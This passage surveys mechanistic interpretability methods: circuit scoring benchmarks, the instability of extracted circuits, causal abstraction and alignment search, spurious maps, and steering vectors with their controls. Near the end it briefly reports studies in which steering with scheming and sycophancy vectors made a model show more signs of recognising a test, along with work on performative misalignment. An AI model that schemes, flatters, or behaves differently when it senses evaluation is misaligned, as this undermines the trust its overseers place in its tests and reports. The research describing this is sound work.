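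One of their prompts asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

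This experiment is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. The result is good evidence that the original model uses an intermediate representation of the state, but it does not show that the graph is complete. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also does not explain why the heads attended where they did. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

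### Scoring a circuit

Researchers test several properties of a proposed circuit:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Corrupt everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains |
| Necessity | Corrupt the circuit itself and measure how much of the behaviour disappears |
| Completeness | Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full network, and check that both change equally |
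| Minimality | Check that every part contributes, or count the share of the network's edges that the circuit uses |

The indirect-object circuit did well on faithfulness but failed some tests of completeness. *MIB* measures faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component corrupted. If these logit differences are 3, 4 and 0, f is 0.75. The score can exceed 1, for instance if the circuit leaves out heads that normally lower the right answer.

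*MIB* therefore reports two summaries over circuits of many sizes. CPR is the average of f, so circuits that outperform the network raise it. CMD is the average distance of f from 1, so lower is better. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, integrated gradients reached a CPR of 3.20. Circuits that exaggerate a behaviour threefold may help someone who wants to strengthen it, but they describe the model poorly.

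*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on this benchmark. The table gives some CMD scores on the hidden test data.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
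| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Filtering out unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The last method also changes how edges are selected. It resamples the data and discards edges that help in some samples and harm in others. No method was best everywhere. On the easier tasks, the leading scores are so close to 0 that the benchmark can hardly distinguish the top methods.

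Vaidyanathan and colleagues added two measures in October 2026. *Kill* measures how necessary a circuit is for a task. *Net* subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks, which guards against calling a general-purpose part a "Donkey Kong transistor". On Qwen3-1.7B, integrated gradients matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but had negative net scores on three.

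JuntaLearner learns which sets of heads do the most damage when corrupted together, starting with large sets and shrinking them. Over 15 combinations of model and task, it averaged 0.65 on kill and 0.48 on net with one configuration per model. Exact patching of single heads scored 0.64 and 0.47, so accounting for interactions barely improved these averages. JuntaLearner saved time on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97.

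A circuit with a better faithfulness score can match the network's answers less often. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the network's, then counted how often it gave the network's answer on new prompts. The circuit with the better score gave fewer matching answers in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

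Geng and colleagues attribute many of these reversals to the corrupted signals around the circuit, which change what its components compute. In 100 selected cases of persistent reversal, restoring some of the intact network's signals corrected 96. For circuits that complete a range of years, 4.4 per cent of pairs were reversed when activations were replaced with those from other prompts, compared with 53.4 per cent when they were replaced with zeros. But the researchers' count of matching answers also comes from circuits surrounded by corrupted signals, so it does not independently measure the true mechanism.

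### Different circuits from the same network

A circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, so a different sample may give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the results vary. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the average effect.

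They also used *bootstrapping*, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with repeats allowed. They extracted a circuit from each and compared the circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts instead.

The choice of method had a larger effect. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of integrated gradients produced circuits with 10 and 28 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20 per cent of prompts. The index slightly overstates the disagreement, because it cannot exceed 0.36 for circuits of these sizes, but seven of the smaller circuit's ten edges are missing from the larger one.

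Méloux and colleagues point out that instability alone doesn't prove that a network has several equally good circuits, because some of the instability may be noise that more data would remove. Their index also counts every edge equally, so a core of edges could be stable even when the edges around it change. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such a core.

The researchers used a copying task in which the model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. Four conditions used words from different frequency bands in the training data, and a fifth was a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

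In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common ones. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with Jaccard indices of 0.385 and 0.366 in the largest model, Pythia-1.4B. A researcher who saw only the graphs might conclude that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism.

The circuits' performance suggests that most of the differences between them come from ACDC selecting among interchangeable routes. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding edges that ACDC had found for just one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. In every model with more than 70 million weights, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of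 the gap between the common edges and the full circuit.

The usual test of necessity would not have revealed this. Removing a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, so each circuit could have been mistaken for the only one.

*Source-level* scoring, a common way of scoring circuits, can also hide how incomplete they are. Suppose ACDC includes the edge from u to v in a circuit but rejects the edge from u to w. *Edge-level* scoring keeps only the edge to v clean, while source-level scoring keeps everything that u sends clean, including what it sends to w. For the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12 per cent with edge-level scoring and about 97 per cent with source-level scoring.

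Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and use a memorised table. Seven learned to do both. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on feedforward layers.

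In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore find separate mechanisms when they exist, at least in small networks built to have them.

The main study covers one family of models and one kind of variation in the input. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results for transfer, but not for circuit size. ACDC made one decision per edge for all token positions, so two frequency bands could use the same edge at different positions without the researchers noticing. They also did not look for specialised features inside components.

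Models that use different circuits for the same task can also use different mechanisms. Earlier studies reported that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve the indirect-object task with different circuits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compared the models' internal representations while altering parts outside the circuits. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them, which supports the earlier reports.

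### Repeated extraction and statistical guarantees

The simplest remedy is to extract the circuit several times. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. ACDC is too slow for that many samples, as the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting the circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the extractions. Requiring an edge to appear every time would be too strict for a network with interchangeable routes, as the 14 per cent result shows. They also recommend testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the others before claiming that two circuits work differently.

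Researchers can also put a confidence interval around a circuit's score. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and they fix the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 0.030. But researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when they look good, which makes the interval invalid.

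*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Amir Asiaee, uses *confidence sequences* instead. With the stated probability, every interval in such a sequence contains the true average, however often the researcher looks. The simplest version widens the margin at 2,000 tests to 0.070. The paper narrows it with a method based on betting. For each possible value of the average, the method tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the method rules out any value for which this happens. In tests on GPT-2 small, the margin shrank to about 0.005.

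Asiaee applied this to indirect-object circuits of 3 to 13 heads, restoring their clean activations in a corrupted run. To certify that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90 per cent of the behaviour on average, the betting method needed 102 tests and the simpler method needed 1,875. Researchers who test many circuits and report the best need stricter intervals, which they can get, for example, by dividing δ by the number of circuits.

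The guarantee applies only to the chosen score, inputs and interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped some internal values between images in both the original and compressed networks. The two networks agreed in 99 per cent of tests when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but in only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. The recovery score for GPT-2 counts anything above full recovery as 1, so a circuit that exaggerates the behaviour gets the same score as one that fully recovers it.

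More tests make the score more precise, but they do not show that the circuit is the right explanation. The 3-head circuit also passed the 90 per cent threshold after 110 tests, and both circuits later passed the 95 per cent threshold. Choosing between them requires a claim about what the heads compute and an experiment in which the two circuits would give different results.

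## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Researchers can express a hypothesis about a network's computation as an algorithm, a short program with named intermediate variables. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. Correct answers don't support this order over others, because a network that added b and c first would give the same answers. The algorithms differ in what should happen when an experimenter changes an intermediate result.

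### One swap in two systems

The test needs two inputs. The *base* input is (1, 2, 3), for which S is 3 and the answer is 6. The *source* input is (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9 and the answer is 15. An *interchange intervention* gives an internal variable the value it takes on the source, while everything else comes from the base:

1. In the algorithm, run the base input but set S to 9. The answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
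2. In the network, run the base input but replace the activations that supposedly hold S with those from the source run.
3. Check whether the network outputs 12.

Step 2 is ordinary activation patching, but the algorithm also predicts the exact output, 12. The network is unlikely to produce 12 by accident, because it is the right answer for neither input.

One match is still weak evidence. If the network first computed T = b + c, swapping T would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. The source (10, 0, 0) separates the two proposals, since swapping S then gives 10 + 3 = 13 and swapping T gives 1 + 0 = 1. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, which is the share of pairs where the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap:

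IIA = (1/n) Σ [N(x, H(x′)) = A(x, S(x′))].

Here x is the base, x′ the source and n the number of pairs. H is the set of activations that supposedly hold S, and N and A are the network's and the algorithm's answers. The bracket is 1 if the answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The choice of pairs affects the score. If the base and the source have the same S, the answer should stay the same, so swapping activations that have nothing to do with the task would also count as a match.

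If the two systems match under every permitted intervention, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler causal model whose responses to interventions match those of the detailed system. In symbols,

τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i),

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm and ω translates interventions. Running the altered network and then translating the result must give the same thing as translating the intervention and running the altered algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe activation patching, path patching and many other methods in these terms. They note that researchers have also applied the idea to weather patterns and human brains, where a few large-scale variables summarise a great many small ones.

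*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a related test in which the answer should stay the same. If S is all that matters at some point in the network, activations from any input with the same S should work equally well there. For the base (1, 2, 3), the experimenter could use activations from (0, 3, 8), where S is also 3, and the answer should still be 6. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any input. The experimenter makes these replacements throughout the network and measures how much of its performance remains. A large drop means that the hypothesis is missing something important. But a hypothesis that includes too much can still pass. For example, the answer would also stay at 6 if the network ignored the supposed S activations.

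### Finding a variable that is spread across neurons

To make the swap, an experimenter has to know which activations hold S, and trained networks rarely keep one variable in one neuron. Suppose the two neurons in a layer compute

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c and h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c,

and the later layers compute 1.4h₂ − 0.2h₁, which equals S + c. The activations are (−0.6, 4.2) on the base and (0.6, 10.8) on the source. Copying only h₁ from the source gives an answer of 5.76, and copying only h₂ gives 15.24. A researcher who tested single neurons would reject the algorithm.

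The network does contain S, though, along the direction r = (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ = S. Moving the base activations along r until S reaches 9 gives (3, 9), and the later layers then output 12. The function that matches activations to the variables they represent is called an *alignment map*. Here it is a rotation of the two axes.

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns the rotation from examples. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the swap as

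h = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base),

where the columns of R are k directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1. Multiplying by Rᵀ reads off the activation's coordinates along these directions, and multiplying by R turns the difference back into activations. In the two-neuron example, k is 1 and R is r. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a place in the network and a value of k.
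2. Draw a base and a source, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer should be after the swap.
3. Make the swap in the network, let the later layers run, and record the probability they give to that answer.
4. Adjust R to raise this probability, keeping the network's own weights frozen.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 over many pairs, then measure IIA on new ones.

The correct answers in step 2 come from the algorithm, so DAS searches for directions that make the network behave as the algorithm predicts. This makes it effective at finding variables that no single neuron holds, but it also means a high score could come from the search itself.

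### How a language model adds months

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that the model's activations for the months lie on a circle, which suggests that the model might answer by moving six steps around it. Alternatively, the model could add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February.

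They first located the variables. If the base question is "two months after April" and the source question is "six months after October", replacing the base's starting month with the source's should give December. The swaps used eight of 4,096 directions. Just before the feedforward part of layer 18, swapping the starting point gave the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Immediately after it, the accuracy of swaps of the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the final answer began to work almost every time. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in layer 18.

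This shows where the calculation happens, but both proposals predict the same answers. To distinguish them, Feucht and colleagues copied activations between tasks. If the model works with ordinary numbers, copying activations from "6+8=" into a question about months should make it answer "February". These swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on such questions without intervention.

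In the opposite direction, activations from "six months after August" should make an addition prompt produce 14. More than 60 per cent of swaps from months prompts gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. This is hard to reconcile with a circle of 12 months, on which 2 and 14 are the same point. For months questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63 per cent of cases, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

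These results are stronger evidence than the high IIA scores because the researchers trained the directions separately for each task, and that training did not reward directions for carrying a sum from one task to another.

### What happens if any map is allowed

A rotation is a simple alignment map, and the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions.

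| Assumption | Meaning | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of text, and of images made of ordinary pixels |
| No lost information | Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding |
| Reachable answers | At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
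| Enough room | Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer | Likely for a large network and a short algorithm |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task when nobody intervenes | Usual, since researchers seldom look for an algorithm in a network that fails |

The addition example shows how the proof constructs the map. Suppose the map has to turn each activation vector into two new coordinates, one for S and one for everything else.

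1. Give every input its own code number, such as 0.17 for (1, 2, 3) and 0.42 for (4, 5, 6). Map the activations for these inputs to (0.17, 0.17) and (0.42, 0.42). Each coordinate alone now identifies the whole input, so anyone with the list of codes can work out S from the first coordinate.
2. Swap the first coordinate. The result is (0.42, 0.17). Every ordinary input has the same code twice, so this pair is unused, and the mathematician building the map is free to decide which activation vector it stands for.
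3. Run the algorithm. The pair identifies both the source and the base, so the answer should be 12. Pick an unused activation vector that makes the network output 12, and let (0.42, 0.17) stand for it.
4. Do the same for every other pair of inputs, and then for the later layers. The pairs are countable, while each answer has uncountably many activation vectors that produce it, so the supply never runs out.

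Step 1 requires every layer to preserve information, and step 3 requires every answer to be reachable. The assumption that the network answers correctly covers runs without a swap, where the map leaves the activations unchanged.

Every interchange intervention now gives the predicted answer. But the addition happens in the map, because its builder used the algorithm to fill it in. The network only has to output 12 when someone puts it into a state that produces 12. The map is in effect an infinite lookup table, and the theorem does not show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

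### Untrained models that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues then checked whether complicated maps can be learned in practice. They used the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The algorithm they tested has a single internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. For the alignment map they used a *reversible network*, a neural network that can be run backwards, which let them turn swapped coordinates back into activations.

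With this map, untrained Pythia models with random weights reached an IIA of 100 per cent at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers. The most likely explanation is that the map itself learned the task.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-weight model through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100 per cent before and after that point. Linear maps scored close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. This makes linear maps seem more trustworthy, an intuition the researchers share but say they cannot justify formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

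The choice of map can also affect which layers appear to contain a variable. In another experiment, a small three-layer network received two pairs of items and had to detect when both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With the reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. A claim that a variable is present in one layer and absent from another may therefore describe only where a linear map can recover it.

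The complicated maps did, however, have low IIA when Sutter and colleagues trained them on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard. Repeating the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights is another, because if a map scores equally well on that copy, its score is not evidence of what the network learned.

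### Which maps and operations explain a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but keep the broad definition. Even a very complicated map gives control over the network, because it specifies what to change to get each answer the algorithm predicts. Under this definition, a network implements every algorithm that some map connects to it. But they say that not all of these true claims of implementation are explanatory.

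Their argument depends on people wanting explanations so that they can predict what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training. Hardly anyone needs to explain only its behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child does this by comparing the shapes, comparing the faces and then comparing the two results, the same method should work with arrows in place of faces. If the child fails with arrows, the supposed variable "these two are the same" was narrower than the explanation required.

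Geiger and colleagues use the same task to show that an intervention on an algorithm may correspond to a very odd operation on the system. A *stepwise* circuit computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether they are equal. A *direct* circuit computes its answer D from all four items at once, and also computes B₁ but never uses it. No part of the direct circuit represents B₂, but B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and D are equal, so a map can translate every state of the direct circuit into a state of the stepwise one.

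Setting B₁ to 0 can change the answer in the stepwise circuit but not in the direct circuit, so an experimenter who wants the same effect there has to replace the rule that computes D. The map allows this, and the two circuits then match under every intervention. Many people would still deny that the direct circuit carries out the stepwise algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to a sense of what makes a good explanation. If an explanation relies on operations foreign to how a system works, there is little reason to expect it to hold for new inputs.

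They do not propose one class of maps for all cases. Linear maps have some support, because later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. But allowing only linear maps would miss real structure. For example, small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to encode a symbol's identity as a vector's direction and the symbol's position as the vector's size. The right restriction may differ between tasks, and between brains and artificial networks.

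The reply is convincing about what to test, but less convincing about how well complexity protects against spurious maps. Geiger and colleagues stress that the maps in the theorem were very hard to find, even with reversible networks. In the small-network experiments, this was true for one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every map. But the results from untrained language models show that reversible networks can learn a spurious map for other algorithms. The low scores on new names support Geiger and colleagues' position better.

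### Many explanations of a tiny network

Rival explanations can also arise without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to list its possible circuits. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", among other ways. The task was to find out which one the network used.

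The first of their two searches started from circuits. They tried every subset of neurons and connections and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

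They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's variables with an IIA of 100 per cent. They found 159 minimal mappings across the two algorithms, with at least one for each, so the test did not identify which algorithm the network carries out.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one mapping, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

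These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. But a value that passes through two layers can be found in both without contradiction. The gate labels also only had to fit the neurons' activations, which is a weaker test than an intervention. The finding that two different algorithms had perfect IIA is harder to dismiss. It comes from a toy network, but circuits extracted from language models also vary with the data and the method.

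Researchers disagree about whether an explanation needs to be unique. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the system, so several can be good at once. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On the other view, an explanation should show what the network is actually doing, and having several accounts with different internal steps leaves that unknown. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a rival. They suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for all of the network's states and justifying whatever an explanation leaves out.

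The pragmatic view works well for XOR, which has only four possible inputs if we ignore the small amount of noise the researchers added. Two algorithms that give the same outputs for all four will never give different ones in use. But a language model can always receive new inputs, and explanations that predict the same outputs for the tested inputs may predict different ones for others. In the months example, ordinary addition explains errors that a rotation around a circle would not.

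Some differences between explanations are harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that every abstraction in which each variable has its own block of coordinates survives recoding the values within each block or moving coordinates to new positions, as long as the record of which coordinates belong to which variable is updated too. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are separate variables and x₁ is replaced with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, then setting x₁ to 0 means copying the current value of x₂ into y₁ instead of setting y₁ to a fixed value.

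### Spurious features in linear maps

Requiring the map to be linear rules out the lookup table in the triviality theorem but not every false match, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026). They begin with a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and add a neuron g that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

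Suppose the model outputs "is" when the activation n along another direction is negative and "are" when it is positive. The activations (g, n) might be (−1, −0.5) on "The man next to the counter" and (1, −0.5) on "The woman next to the counter", so the model continues both sentences with "is". An experimenter takes the sentence about the man as the base and the one about the woman as the source, and swaps the activation along the direction halfway between g and n. The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the swapped direction is (1, 1). Adding it to the base gives (0, 0.5), so the model outputs "are". The subject's gender therefore appears to control whether the verb is plural, although g has no effect on the verb.

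Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if both directions exist, do not coincide, and separate the inputs widely enough relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

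Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation, with an added linear transformation of two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such maps made the subject's gender strongly affect the number of the verb. Plain rotations had some effect too, but a less consistent one. No researcher would seriously propose this algorithm, so the false match does little harm in itself.

The second case is more troubling because the algorithm is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4 and carry 1 to the tens. *MIB*, the interpretability benchmark, includes the hypothesis that language models use such a carry variable, but researchers using rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B. If the variable exists, swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the model's answer for 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. The more flexible maps could produce such changes with high accuracy.

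Further checks suggested that the model did not use the feature to add. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. When Sutter and colleagues removed both directions from the layer, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right. It got 99.1 per cent right when intact, and about the same when they removed two random directions. They could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would require. By contrast, for the genuine feature behind ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

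The ablation is not conclusive, because other components may have compensated for the loss. The model may also store a carry variable in a way no linear map can access. The study of months used only rotations, and its directions worked across tasks, so the finding does not overturn it. But a parasite feature can combine two directions that are both active on ordinary inputs, so there may be no unusual internal state to reveal it. This differs from an earlier dispute over subspace patching, which concerned dormant directions.

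## Adding a direction to the activations: steering

Activation patching and interchange interventions need a second run to supply the new activations. *Steering* does not. The experimenter adds a fixed vector to the network's activations,

h′ = h + αv,

and lets the later layers run. Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the *steering vector*, and the number α sets the strength and sign of the push. *Detecting the Disturbance* and many other studies first scale v to length 1, so that α alone gives the size of the change.

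### Where the vector comes from

The steering vector v is usually a difference of means. The researcher runs the network on prompts that have some property and prompts that lack it, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the activations average (3, 1) on formal prompts and (1, 0) on informal ones, v is (2, 1). *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a similar method. It pairs prompts that ask a model to talk about a concept with prompts that ask it to talk about anything, and extracts the main direction in which the pairs differ. Adding the vector for "cat" makes the model bring up cats unprompted.

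A researcher can also use the weights of a probe, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, as the steering direction. The autoencoder represents an activation as a sum of feature vectors, and steering adds more of the chosen feature's vector.

A difference-of-means vector includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. The LessWrong post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* tries to separate two parts of one such vector, built from prompts about automated grading. One part concerns whether a machine or a human does the grading, and the other concerns whether the grade depends on correctness or quality. Their cosines with the original vector are 0.45 and 0.46, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering with the original vector alone would not show which part caused the effect.

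### Dose and response

If the later layers only took a weighted sum of the activations, the response would be a straight line:

w · h′ = w · h + α(w · v).

Suppose this sum is the logit difference between "are" and "is", and w · v is 2. On a prompt where the difference starts at −1, the answer changes once α passes 0.5, while on one where it starts at −4, α must exceed 2. The same α can therefore change the answer on one prompt and not on another.

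Real networks depart from the line, partly because they rescale the stream to a roughly standard length before each component reads it. If h has length L and v is at right angles to it, the rescaling multiplies the original activation by

L / √(L² + α²).

| Strength of the push | Original activation that remains |
|---|---|
| α = L/2 | 89% |
| α = L | 71% |
| α = 3L | 32% |
| α = 10L | 10% |

When the added vector is very large, later components receive nearly the same input whatever the prompt was, so they lose the information they need for grammar and facts as well as for the behaviour under study. Adding such a large vector also pushes activations outside the range that ordinary text produces.

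*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that text from both a Qwen and a Llama model became less coherent as steering strength increased, and that strong steering often produced garbled or irrelevant text. Researchers therefore limit the steering strength. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) measures responses only at strengths that do not degrade the output, and *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) excludes results where the model wrote invalid code on more than 10 per cent of examples.

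Discarding individual bad answers is riskier, because the steering vector causes them. If 60 of 100 answers are garbled and 20 of the other 40 show the behaviour, the rate is 50 per cent among the usable answers but 20 per cent overall.

### What a successful push shows

If steering changes a behaviour, the added vector was enough to change it on the tested prompts. The network may still make no use of that direction when left alone. Take the network that chooses between "is" and "are", where h₁ is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and add a number h₃ that is 0 on all ordinary text:

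logit difference ("are" minus "is") = 4h₁ + 2h₃.

For a singular subject, the logit difference is −4, and adding 3 to h₃ raises it to 2, so the network answers "are". For a plural subject, the difference is 4, and subtracting 3 from h₃ lowers it to −2, so the network answers "is". Steering h₃ changes the answer in both cases, although h₃ does not normally affect it.

The experimenter can expose this by deleting the part of h along v, which changes nothing for h₃. Subtracting a vector is a different test, because it still pushes h, only in the opposite direction. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses both addition and subtraction on a model's decision to use an external tool, trying to induce tool use on some prompts and suppress it on others. This is a good check against a vector that works in only one direction, but h₃ would pass it.

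Removal can fail to show an effect for other reasons, such as backup components, so researchers need several controls:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random vector of the same length | Any push of this size would have the same effect |
| The vector for an unrelated or competing concept | Any meaningful push would have the same effect |
| Removing the part of h along v | The direction affects behaviour only when someone adds to it |
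| Prompts not used to build the vector | The vector works only on the prompts it came from |

The random vector is the weakest control. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so it barely moves the activations along the directions that matter to later layers. A vector for another concept comes from real activations, so it is much more likely to affect the output.

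In the sycophancy study, adding a vector for scheming to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, increased signs that the model recognised a test. Adding a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased those signs by a similar amount. A researcher who had tried only the first vector might have concluded that scheming had a special connection with recognising tests.

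*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) turns the comparison into a formal test. It builds vectors for two rival frameworks, A and B, by the same recipe and from the same data, and compares their effects on how strongly the answers follow A:

specificity for A = effect of vector A on score A − effect of vector B on score A.

If both vectors raise the score by 2 points, the specificity is 0, even though vector A looks successful by itself. The study found the vectors interchangeable. To check that the scores can distinguish the frameworks, it also uses an ordinary instruction as a positive control, which must raise the score for the requested framework and lower the other.

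### How reliable steering is

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues as evidence that steering vectors are brittle across prompts. In that study, a vector's effect varied greatly from one input to another, and for some inputs it shifted the output in the wrong direction.

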